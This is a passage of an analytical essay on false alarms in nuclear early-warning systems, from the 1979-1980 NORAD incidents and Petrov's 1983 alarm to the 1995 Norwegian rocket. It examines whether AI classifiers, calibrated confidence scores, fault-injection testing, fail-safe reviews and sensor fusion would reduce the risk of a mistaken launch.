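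President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time activated his "nuclear football," which lets a Russian president consult his military advisers and review the situation. Forden is fairly confident that the device showed no attack, because Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields around the clock. The lack of a satellite warning would have been good evidence against a mass launch from land, but it could not rule out a single missile from a submarine. The rocket's path was better evidence against that, once the radars had followed it for long enough.

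Notice of the launch had gone out beforehand, but it either did not reach the people watching the radar or failed to reassure them. Forden estimates that the alarm lasted less than ten minutes. His claim that Russia was "poised" for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack seems too strong, since his own evidence is that Yeltsin opened a communications device whose display probably showed no attack.

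### Would a better classifier have helped?

False warnings can come from sensor noise, a real object that someone misreads, corrupted data or human error. A classifier, which is software that decides whether a signal is a missile or something harmless, can help with only some of these causes.

| Cause | Cases | Would a better classifier have prevented the alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Radar echoes from the Moon, 1960; sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Probably, if it had learned from similar conditions |
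| Real object misread | Rocket body in orbit, October 1979; Soviet training launch, March 1980; Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Probably in October 1979, less likely in the others |
| Corrupted data | Simulated attack, November 1979; radar test, 5 March 1980; faulty chip, June 1980 | No, except perhaps in the radar test |
| Human error | Wrong switch, 6 March 1980; possibly November 1979 | No |

AI shows the most promise for reducing false warnings caused by sensor noise, but 1983 may have been the first time the Soviet satellites were exposed to that alignment of Sun and clouds. If so, software that learns from past examples would have had none to use. Its designers would have had to anticipate the problem and simulate it, in which case they could also have chosen a different orbit.

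Software would have had a better chance of catching the October 1979 false alarm. The Mount Hebo radar mistook a rocket body about to fall out of a low orbit for a missile, and reported both a launch and a point of impact. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, received a call at four in the morning. He wrote that the experience was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). GAO found that inadequate computers forced NORAD to track most of the more than 4,000 objects in space with less accurate methods. Better tracking might have identified the rocket body.

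In March 1980 the warning system correctly detected a missile after Soviet forces launched four from near the Kuril Islands as part of their training. It was unclear where one of them was going. Its possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). Better software might have narrowed that range sooner, but some uncertainty would have remained until the missile had flown further. Marsh writes that the sensor site saw no launch in any of the six threat assessment cases, but that cannot be right for this one.

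The Norwegian rocket flew much like a missile, so a classifier that used only its motion might have made the same mistake as the radar crew. Knowing about the launch notice would have helped the crew more.

A better classifier could have made the false alarm of November 1979 worse. The data realistically imitated a Soviet attack, so software that recognised such attacks more accurately would have classified this one as real with more confidence. In June 1980 the quality of the classifier made no difference, because NORAD's analysis was correct throughout and the error entered afterwards, when the equipment turned the result into a message. A much simpler program could have caught the error by checking that the outgoing message matched the analysis. NORAD added such a check after the alarms, along with a display of what it was sending.

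Of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, two began with real objects and two with corrupted data. None came from the kind of background noise that caused many routine conferences. So software such as Northrop Grumman's track filter could save crews a great deal of work without preventing most of the alarms that reached senior officers. This comparison uses very few cases, and the senators' account does not give the causes of the two conferences in 1978.

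AI could also make corrupted data harder to recognise. In June 1980 the numbers on the screen were visibly absurd. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* asks what would have happened if the screen had instead shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the software had produced the assessment.

### How close did they come?

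Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980. The machines produced false information, but people recognised it and did nothing irrevocable. Senior leaders controlled every one of the many steps between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. No missile attack conference, the only level of conference that required the President, had ever taken place.

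The Senate report lists four threat conferences in 1979 and 1980 alone, although none of them brought in the President. Defenders of the system sometimes make claims that the record doesn't support. For example, an article on Warrior Maven, a defence website, states that no threat conference has ever been convened.

The political scientist Scott Sagan is the best-known advocate of the opposing view, that luck played a large part. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the National Security Archive summarises, he argued that the false alarms could have turned out much worse in a period of high tension or while the Soviet Union was testing missiles. He also thought that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed. Chatham House expressed similar concern in its 2014 study of cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used.

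Some of the evidence strongly supports Sagan. NORAD had recognised the danger of testing on live computers but could not get the money to stop. The coincidence he feared was also plausible, since the Soviet training launch that led to a threat assessment conference came only eleven weeks before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, officers who checked the sensors would have found real missiles in flight.

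False warnings also occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis, some of them involving NORAD, and they remained almost unknown for many years. The calm of 1979 and 1980 therefore cannot be taken for granted. Hart and Goldwater worried that stray data might distract officers from a real attack that followed it.

Six serious alarms passed without a missile attack conference, but that rules out only a very high risk per alarm. If each alarm had a 39% chance of reaching the President, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the six would have done so.

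The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 failed to convince officers because they could compare the display with satellites and radars that the fault had not affected. The system was designed to allow that comparison, but it was partly luck that the sensors were quiet at the time. Even then, the check was slow to end the incident. On 3 June 1980, NORAD reported within about three minutes that its sensors had detected nothing, but the Pentagon still opened a threat assessment conference 21 minutes later. Hart and Goldwater explain the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* finds that explanation too generous, since all the command posts already believed the data were false.

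The safe outcome of the Soviet false alarm in 1983 looks more like luck. Petrov sensibly reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, but this depended on the fault showing so few. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the glare had looked like hundreds of missiles. Petrov's reasoning would have failed in Colorado in November 1979, when the screens showed 1,400.

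## Whether AI lowers the false-alarm rate, and how anyone could tell

Petrov had no tool that could compare the signals from his satellite with thousands of recorded launches, or warn him that the Sun was at an unusual angle. Modern software could do both, and much of the case for AI in strategic warning is that it could help with tasks like these.

### The case for AI

A classifier can be trained on every recorded launch, more than even a long-serving officer has seen. Its performance also doesn't drop on a night shift, which matters in a job with so many false tracks to dismiss.

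AI might also watch for failing sensors, as Agahi proposes. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, suggests using AI to monitor the networks that link warning centres for failures too. If some satellites stopped working, the software could also find military, commercial or allied ones to replace them.

Newer, more sensitive sensors will produce more false tracks, so false alarms would rise even without AI. A crew of the same size would have to spend less time on each track or raise the alarm threshold and miss more real threats.

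Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. They think militaries that use it well could also prevent accidents in nuclear operations and give leaders more time in a crisis. But the comparison with airlines is too favorable, because airlines operate so many flights that engineers soon learn about rare faults, and nuclear attack warning provides no comparable experience.

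Some measurements support the claim that AI lowers the false-alarm rate. Northrop Grumman's trial produced 80% fewer false tracks and lost no real events, which would make the odds that a remaining track is real five times higher. Astronomers have had similar results with a filter in regular use on the ATLAS survey, which looks for asteroids that might hit the Earth and has to separate real moving objects from strings of false detections. According to *A Two-Stage Deep Learning Detection Classifier for the ATLAS Asteroid Survey* (2021), the software can keep 97% to 99% of the real objects while letting through 15% of the false ones. Cutting that 15% to 2% would have lost many more real objects, which the astronomers considered worse.

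Software can also recognise types of satellite from very little data. In *Characterization of LEO Satellites With All-Sky Photometric Signatures* (2022), a classifier used brightness and viewing angle to tell two kinds of Starlink satellite apart. It correctly identified 96.5% of the standard ones and 86% of those with a visor that blocks sunlight. Its accuracy rose with the number of observations, which can be collected over repeated passes of a satellite. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, which leaves much less time to collect observations.

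These results make it likely that AI can reduce the number of false tracks that crews have to dismiss. They do not measure how often a system would produce an alarm serious enough to reach a president.

### What the software learns from

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, warns that software without data from a real nuclear conflict could fail in one. The lack of such data is a serious problem for judging what a launch means, but a modest one for recognising a single missile.

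McDonnell and colleagues explain that crises and wars are rare and each is different, so most training data come from peacetime, when the same act can mean something else. In their example, software might learn from peacetime data that a massive cyberattack could justify a nuclear response. But in the middle of a war with thousands of casualties, a cyberattack instead of a missile strike might be a step towards de-escalation.

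Their report describes AI as narrow and brittle, which fits current language models less well than it fitted the systems of 2023. A current model can discuss how the meaning of a cyberattack depends on the circumstances. But there are still almost no real cases against which to test its judgement.

Developers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. If it leaves out some of the clutter and damage of a real war, software may learn to recognise the simulator's simplified version of an attack. Tests have the same problem. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that when the Air Force tested its infrared warning satellites in 2019, it could not imitate some emerging threats to them. *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the office also described gaps in the simulations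 used for new interceptors. The interceptors are a different system, but both have to deal with the same changing missiles and countermeasures.

A crisis would also bring conditions missing from the training data. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that when a country introduces or modifies a weapon, developers have to add it to the software's training. They can't do that for a missile that an enemy has kept secret until the war. In another example, from McDonnell and colleagues, a headquarters loses contact with several warning sensors. The cause could be a technical fault or the start of an attack, and software that wrongly classified a fault as an attack could push a leader towards escalation.

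A warning system can report a false alarm with high confidence, which makes the error more dangerous. The Soviet system in 1983 reported its false launches with the "highest" confidence, according to Horowitz and colleagues, while Petrov put the odds that they were real at about even. That system used fixed rules, not modern machine learning, but a classifier can also give a false alarm with high confidence if sunlight on a cloud resembles the launches in its training data.

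### What "90 percent confidence" means

Calibration is how closely the confidence given to statements matches how often they prove true. The "confidence-scored alerts" the Pentagon wants would be far more useful if they were well calibrated.

Crews can check a 90% rating if it is the chance that a track is a real missile, but not if it is the chance that the country is under nuclear attack.

The software's rating also depends on the mix of cases in its training data. Developers often train software on a much higher share of attacks than it will encounter in use. Suppose half the training cases are simulated attacks. A rating of 90% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If one real case in a million is an attack, the true chance of an attack at that rating is about 1 in 110,000. Even if the base rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be less than 1%.

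Engineers can correct for this with the formula

true odds = stated odds × (real odds of an attack before the alarm / odds in the training data).

With the same training data and a base rate of one in a million, the software would have to show about 99.99999% before an attack was really 90% likely. Correcting the displayed figure requires a base rate, and nobody knows the right one. It might be safer to display the likelihood ratio and leave the prior probability to the officers and leaders, who would then have to state their assumption openly.

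Average scores can hide bad calibration when attacks are very rare. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups cases by their stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the actual results over all cases. Suppose software rates 78,000 harmless events in a year, giving one a 90% chance of being an attack and the rest a chance of effectively zero. Its calibration error would be about 0.00001, where zero is perfect, even though its only alarm was wrong. A buyer should therefore ask for the calibration of the alarms alone.

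A run of false alerts in peacetime can give officers good reason to stop believing a 90% rating. If the rating were accurate and the alerts were independent, three alerts in a row at that level would all be false only once in 1,000 times. But without a real attack, no record of any length could show that the rating was right.

### How well calibrated current models are

Recent tests of language models give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

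The test used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed at random and honestly gave 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one human tester, who had a minute for each question. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was among Google's newest in the test, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

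The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the good results partly reflect correct answers. All the models now have more capable successors. But Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern matters for warning because a warning officer mostly needs help with the hard cases.

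A later model's confidence far exceeded its accuracy in a test on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August to choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 were left. The model's estimates of its chances averaged 62%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10%. It often treated a plausible first step as most of a proof.

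Predicting success in mathematics is different from judging a radar track, and a sensor classifier calculates its scores differently from a language model that puts its confidence into words. But an analyst assessing an enemy's preparations for war would be asking a model for a similar kind of estimate, on an unfamiliar problem with few past results to learn from. Just as the mathematicians looked only at problems the model rated at 50% or more, leaders would see only events that software had rated as dangerous. Overconfident errors are likely to be more common among cases selected this way than among all cases.

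The estimates were still useful for ranking. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 7% of the rest. A warning centre could use scores like these to decide which tracks a person should examine first, without treating the scores as probabilities of attack.

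Well-calibrated software could still mislead a leader through loose language. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader asking whether there is evidence that an attack is "likely". The software treats "likely" as a chance above 50% and answers yes, but the leader understands the word to mean something closer to certainty. Showing the estimated probability would avoid that misunderstanding, provided the estimate was reliable.

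### How long a clean record has to be

If serious false alarms occur at random at a steady rate of r per year, the chance that a warning system runs for T years without one is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. After T years without a serious false alarm, we can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/T per year.

DOT&E gives dates for three test periods for the infrared satellites: autumn 2012, spring 2013 and 2019. The table shows what we could conclude about serious false alarms if none occurred during each of these periods, or during some longer ones.

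| Time without a serious false alarm | Highest rate that the record leaves open |
|---|---|
| 32 days (spring 2013) | 34 a year |
| 61 days (autumn 2012) | 18 a year |
| 95 days (2019) | 12 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 10 years | 3 in 10 years |
| 3,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years |

These tests had other purposes and served some of them well. In the tests before the Air Force accepted the system in 2013, it detected and reported every real or simulated missile event. But a few weeks or months of testing can provide almost no evidence of how often an alarm will occur if it should happen less than once in a lifetime.

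If real attacks happen once in 1,000 years, it would take about 3,000 years without a serious false alarm to show that such alarms are rarer than attacks. A single false alarm during that time would raise the total to about 4,700 years. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, since strictly speaking each retraining produces a new system with no track record. And a peacetime record is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate in a crisis.

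A reduction in routine false tracks is much easier to show than a reduction in serious false alarms. With about 6,500 potential missile events a month, one month of data would be enough to measure an 80% reduction to within about one percentage point. A modest reduction in serious false alarms would take years to detect. If the old system produced one a year, three years without any would be fairly good evidence that the new system was better. But even if AI had cut the rate to one every five years, the chance of going three years without any would be only about 55%.

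The same rule applies to misses, with the number of real missiles in place of years. Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in Northrop Grumman's trial. If they were as rare as in normal operations, there were only about 83 among the 100,000. A filter that discards none of 83 could still have a true miss rate as high as 3.6%. Showing that the filter discards fewer than one real missile in 1,000 would take about 3,000 real tracks, or 50 years of data at five real events a month. At the six to 20 missiles a shift that Hayes cites, it would take less than a year. The developers may have added real tracks to the trial, which would make its result stronger.

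### Testing without waiting

Engineers can speed up testing by replaying archived sensor data through the new software. They can get through ten years of recordings in days and already know which tracks were real. But the test still covers only ten years, so finding no false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of 3 in 10 years. The method assumes that the future will resemble the archive and that the developers did not train the software on the same recordings. It can also miss faults outside the sensors, such as the faulty chip of June 1980.

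Simulation can supply examples of attacks that the real record lacks, including hundreds of missiles launched at once and sensors failing one after another. It is the only practical way to estimate the hit rate against a large attack. It also helps engineers study rare conditions that cause false alarms, such as the sun glare of 1983, if it imitates them well. If the simulator makes every false launch look slightly artificial, the software's good score will not predict how it performs in real operations.

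In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults and see whether the system raises an alarm. They might cut the links to several sensors, freeze a clock, alter numbers in a message or feed in old test data. This tests for the kind of fault that caused the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Suppose a new system has three such faults a year, the upper end of NORAD's estimate in 1980, and engineers inject 300 varied faults without causing a serious alarm. They can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such faults would cause one, which means fewer than three serious alarms per 100 years from this source. Waiting for 300 such faults to occur on their own would take a century. With 9,000 injected faults and no serious alarm, the upper limit would be one per 1,000 years.

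That calculation depends on the list of faults, and if the dangerous one is missing, thousands of successful tests will give false comfort. Engineers also need to run the tests on separate equipment, or they could cause a false alarm themselves, as happened at NORAD in 1979.

In shadow running, the new software receives live data while crews continue to use the old system. Engineers record where the two disagree and investigate each case. This tests the software on real weather, launches and equipment problems without the risk that its mistakes will reach a commander. But building a clean record this way takes as long as the period the record covers, and shadow running can't show how crews would behave if they relied on the software. Testing that requires exercises in which crews use the software and it sometimes gives them wrong answers.

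Higgins recommends that warning systems remain able to work without AI in case it fails. Keeping the older system would also let engineers compare each new version with it.

### Fail-safe reviews

Some faults are easier to find by inspection than by testing. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams calls on every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new kind of fail-safe review that takes AI into account. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, defines a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

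The United States has carried out two nuclear fail-safe reviews. According to China-US Focus, the first review's commission, in 1992, considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea and devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. Congress ordered the second review in a defence law for 2022. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it covered nuclear weapons, command and control, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. One aim was to find safeguards against mistaken use after a false warning. The review was finished in 2024, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Advances Global Nuclear Fail-Safe in Beijing*.

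Isabelle Williams wants future reviews to look beyond the formal command system, because AI is also entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and decision support. Reviewers would have to find out where AI is in use and what weaknesses it creates. They would also have to question earlier reviews' assumptions that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. The 3/T rule supports her doubts about testing, but it applies equally to the older systems, which also could not be tested for 3,000 years.

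To assess false alarms, reviewers would need to know what data the software was trained on, how well calibrated its alarms are, which faults engineers have deliberately introduced to test it, and whether the crew can switch it off and keep working. They should also look for known problems that nobody has fixed, such as NORAD's lack of a separate test computer before November 1979. An independent review that Congress listened to might have secured the money for one in time.

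The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that the Pentagon assess such risks, including software vulnerabilities and answers a model made up, as it adds AI to nuclear command systems. That would help with timing, the main weakness of fail-safe reviews. The two American reviews were more than 30 years apart, but developers may have to retrain warning software whenever another country introduces a new missile. A major retraining should therefore trigger at least a smaller review, with replay and fault injection repeated before crews use the new version.

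## Independent confirmation and merged sensor data

No test could last long enough to show that a single warning system raises a serious false alarm less than once in 1,000 years. An easier way to reach such a low rate is to require two imperfect systems to agree. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two physically different kinds of sensor, in the United States mainly infrared satellites and radars, must both show an attack before anyone believes it. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that the rule exists to minimise false positives and give decision-makers as much confidence as possible.

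### Why agreement is worth so much

If two sensors make their errors independently, their likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after both alarms = odds before × L₁ × L₂.

Suppose each of two sensors catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one harmless case in 1,000. An alarm from one sensor then has a likelihood ratio of 900, and alarms from both have a combined ratio of 810,000. If one case in a million is an attack, an alarm from one sensor is real about 0.09% of the time, while an alarm from both is real about 45% of the time. This makes dual phenomenology the main answer to the base-rate problem.

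Requiring both sensors to agree means missing more attacks. If each sensor independently catches 90% of attacks, both will catch only 81%. But relying on a single sensor of this quality would miss far more if engineers raised its threshold until false alarms fell to one in a million. In the bell-curve model, it would catch only about 35% of attacks.

### When errors share a cause

The multiplication fails if something can fool both sensors at once. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to model it is to assume that a fixed share of each sensor's errors also affects the other. If that share is 5%, both sensors give a false alarm in about 51 cases per million instead of one.

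| | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 0.09% |
| Two sensors, no shared causes | 1 in 1 million | 810,000 | 45% |
| Two sensors, 1% shared | 1 in 91,000 | 74,000 | 6.9% |
| Two sensors, 5% shared | 1 in 20,000 | 16,000 | 1.6% |
| Two sensors, 10% shared | 1 in 9,900 | 8,000 | 0.8% |

With 5% shared, the second sensor makes the evidence about 18 times stronger, not 900 times.

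The shares in the table are realistic for industrial equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe a checklist in an international safety standard that gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. They also report criticism that its scores seem arbitrary. The checklist covers sensors that fail to respond, often of the same type, so it is only a rough guide to false alarms from a satellite and a radar. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concludes from experience at American nuclear power plants that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, because they can defeat built-in redundancy.

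Adding more sensors doesn't solve the problem, because in this model a shared cause affects every sensor at once. If 5% of false alarms have a shared cause, a third sensor would remove only the one false agreement per million cases that came from coincidence, leaving about 50.

Shared causes matter even more when false alarms are counted over time. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each raise one serious false alarm a year, and a radar alarm counts as confirmation if it comes within 15 minutes after a satellite alarm. Coincidence alone would produce a false confirmation about once in 35,000 years. If 5% of the false alarms had a shared cause, there would be one about every 20 years. With one real attack per 1,000 years, the proportion of confirmed alarms that are real would drop from about 97% to under 2%.

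Engineers who want to know how far to trust a confirmed alarm should therefore spend most of their effort looking for shared causes. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared software, staff, procedures and location among the places to look, and for missile warning the list should also include real rockets.

A satellite and a radar can both correctly report a harmless rocket, because it has hot exhaust and reflects radar. Their agreement shows that a missile or rocket is in flight, but not that it is part of an attack. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 resembled a Trident missile in flight. Its burnt-out third stage trailed behind it much as a Trident's discarded first stage would, its fourth stage had a similar speed and height to a Trident's second, and it dropped its nose cone at a similar point. A radar crew might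 have taken these similarities as three separate pieces of evidence, although they all came from one rocket that happened to be built in a similar way.

In 1995, the lack of an alert from Russian satellites was reassuring because they were watching the American missile fields. The lack of an alert is good evidence against an attack only if the sensor would have detected one. Forden and colleagues write that by 2000, so many Russian satellites had failed that the main group could keep watch for at most 17 hours a day. For the rest of the day, the lack of an alert from those satellites was not evidence against an attack.

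### Independent sensors and independent judgements

Two sensors of the same kind can also check each other, but less thoroughly. The American missile-warning instruction of 2011 rates satellite coverage of a region as fully capable only if two satellites can see all of it from different angles. Hayes explains that this "stereo" view helps crews locate and identify a missile. Stereo coverage also prevents some false alarms, because, as Forden and colleagues point out, reflected sunlight is much less likely to trigger false detections on two satellites in different positions at the same moment. But both satellites detect infrared light, so the instruction treats stereo coverage separately from dual phenomenology, which requires radar as well.

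Independent judgement is different from independent sensors. Two officers who study the same satellite image may catch each other's mistakes, but neither can tell from the image alone that the satellite is faulty. If one officer or program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, the sensors are independent but the judgement is not, and a single misunderstanding can make two harmless readings look like an attack. Two AI models trained on the same simulated attacks have a similar weakness, even if different companies built them.

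Confirming an alarm requires both kinds of independence. In November 1979, officers could check the false display against satellite and radar data because the fault had not affected that data.

A crisis can weaken the rule requiring independent confirmation without anyone formally dropping it. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their model of mistaken launches. Blair wrote that, in practice, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Once intelligence pointed to war, a false alarm from one sensor could therefore count as confirmation.

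In the two-sensor example, that change would raise the false-alarm rate from one in a million to about one in 500, because either sensor would now be enough. False alarms would be 2,000 times as common, while the crisis in the earlier example made an attack only about 500 times as likely, so a "high-confidence" alarm would be less believable during the crisis than before it. If 5% of false alarms already shared a cause, the change would make false alarms only about 40 times as common, and a "high-confidence" alarm would be more believable during the crisis. Either way, NORAD would be counting the tension twice, once in the prior probability and once as if it were a sensor.

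Blair also wrote that NORAD worried about sabotage and jamming, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack. One false alarm and one broken sensor could then have satisfied a rule meant to require two working sensors. Barrett and colleagues describe a more careful Russian practice, in which radars alone can trigger an attack signal but may have to meet stricter criteria and track the target for longer.

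### What merging gains and hides

AI can combine data from several sensors before anyone decides what each one shows. Engineers call this sensor fusion, and it has support in several countries. Tamburrini (2023) quotes a US commission that recommended AI for early warning, launch detection and "multi-sensor fusion". The Pentagon has requested something similar, a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine".

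Merging sensor scores keeps information that the two-sensor rule discards. The rule uses only whether each score passes its threshold. If the radar score is just below its threshold and the satellite score is far above, the rule produces no warning, although the two scores together may be strong evidence of an attack. Software that adds the scores can use that evidence. In the bell-curve model, two sensors of the quality assumed above would catch about 92% of attacks with merged scores, compared with 81% under the two-sensor rule, at the same false-alarm rate of one in a million.

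But the merged alarm no longer requires the sensors to agree. In this example, a typical attack scores 4.4 on each sensor, and each sensor's own alarm sounds at 3.1. The merged alarm sounds when the two scores add up to about 6.7. If a fault makes the satellite score 7 while the radar shows an ordinary 0, the merged alarm still sounds. The software treats the 7 as overwhelming evidence because a bell curve makes such a score almost impossible without an attack, but real equipment produces extreme readings more often than a bell curve predicts.

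If this fault occurs in one case in 100,000, false alarms from the merged system become about seven times as common, while those under the two-sensor rule rise by only about 1%. The merged system can therefore be better on average but worse at handling the faults that dual phenomenology is meant to catch. Designers could cap the influence of any one sensor, but that would give up some of the accuracy gained by merging.

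A person who sees only the merged verdict may not notice that one sensor is responsible for it. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional sergeant at a missile-warning base in 2028 who used to check each warning against the sensor's settings and raw data. New machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible, and he has less than two minutes to evaluate and report an incoming missile. If the tool shows only "attack, 97%", he can't tell whether the satellite and the radar agree. Designers of real warning systems also have to choose whether to show operators the data behind a verdict.

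Merging can also create a shared cause of false alarms where none existed. A satellite and a radar on opposite sides of the world have little in common until the same program processes their data. If a defect in that program makes harmless data from both look like an attack once in 100,000 cases, the result is about the same as the 1% row in the table. The NRC similarly warns that shared resources in power plants' digital controls can reduce independence, and that a hidden software defect can disable several backup channels together.

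Hays notes that the current American infrared satellites have passed a strict certification process for nuclear warning. Large networks of newer American satellites will supply data of mixed quality, often without that certification. He asks how much weight their data should get, and how anyone can assure the safety of the whole system when AI helps to combine the data. If dozens of these satellites carry the same sensor and run the same software, their agreement may add little to a report from one of them.

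### The evidence on China

China has the equipment for dual phenomenology. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, it has infrared satellites and several large warning radars, which together could support a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead explodes. It is less clear whether Chinese commanders must wait for both kinds of sensor to detect an attack.

In an April 2026 study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Richter and Tom conclude that China "likely lacks" this safeguard. They base this partly on the priority that Chinese military writing gives to speed. For example, an official at a research academy of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, received praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

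Richter and Tom infer that China may prefer AI-assisted methods to a rule that two separate systems must agree. Their evidence includes studies from 2017 and 2018 in which researchers with military ties used AI-assisted models to combine a missile's features from several sensors into one result. Another study, by people at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, aimed to make detection faster and more automatic. Several Chinese analysts also expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

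They acknowledge that merging data doesn't necessarily mean that China has no such rule, and that secrecy makes it hard to judge with high confidence. They close with the claim that China does not seem to be pursuing robust requirements as a strategic priority, which is milder than "likely lacks."

The milder version is easier to defend. A paper on recognising missiles describes what engineers can build and need not mention who has to agree before a launch. A Chinese reader who interpreted American procurement notices the same way might conclude that the United States was abandoning dual phenomenology. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, found data-fusion algorithms among thousands of Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. The requests confirm a broad interest in merging data, but they cover military command, intelligence and targeting in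 general.

Some Chinese writers also take false alarms seriously. In 2021 an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 2024 the retired senior colonel Zhou Bo warned that higher nuclear readiness would produce more false alarms. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. But a human who makes the final decision based on one merged verdict still has no independent confirmation of an attack.

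Richter and Tom name three signs that would point towards dual phenomenology in China:

- evidence that merged results only advise or support the people assessing an attack
- separate algorithms or assessments for each type of sensor
- more discussion by political leaders of false alarms in strategic warning

They find few of these signs in Chinese military journals at present. The United States keeps its detailed certification rules secret, so it would not be surprising if China had a rule that never appeared in a journal.

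### Keeping a separate assessment for each sensor

The second of those signs is also the best answer to the worry about merging. A warning system can merge data and still require confirmation if it also keeps a separate assessment from each sensor. Hays similarly writes that fusion software should filter out decoys and false signals while preserving corroboration from independent sensors.

The crew could use the merged score to decide what to look at, where a low threshold makes sense and the extra accuracy is useful. Any step towards a launch would still require the satellite and radar assessments to each show an attack separately. Different teams should write the software for each assessment, and neither program should receive the other's output. The display should show both assessments next to the merged score, so that the crew can see whether a score of 97% comes from one sensor or both.

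The merged score must not count as a third independent source, since it contains no new observation. The American network already deals with a simple version of this problem. According to Hayes, it sends the same sensor report over a fast line and over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. The receiving centre then has to delete the second copy so that nobody processes it as another event. AI makes duplicates harder to spot. If a language model includes a satellite alert in an intelligence summary, an officer may read the summary as separate support for the alert.

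This design loses some of the benefit of merging because the hit rate for the most serious decisions returns to 81%. That loss is reasonable for a country whose forces would survive a first strike. A more serious concern is that people might not follow the rule. Richter and Tom expect that, with missiles on the way, operators might rely on a high-confidence merged verdict instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree. It would help to use equipment that can't label an alarm "confirmed" until both assessments are in, but commanders could still act on an unconfirmed alarm.

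### Weapons that are hard to confirm twice

Dual phenomenology suits ballistic missiles, which have very hot engines and then follow a predictable path through space. Cruise missiles and bombers can change course, and they give off much less heat, so infrared satellites may not detect them. Suppose a satellite detects 20% of cruise missiles and radar detects 60%. If the detections are independent, both will detect only 12%. A rule that requires both sensors to detect a missile would then miss 88% of them, and dropping the rule would bring back the false alarms of a single sensor.

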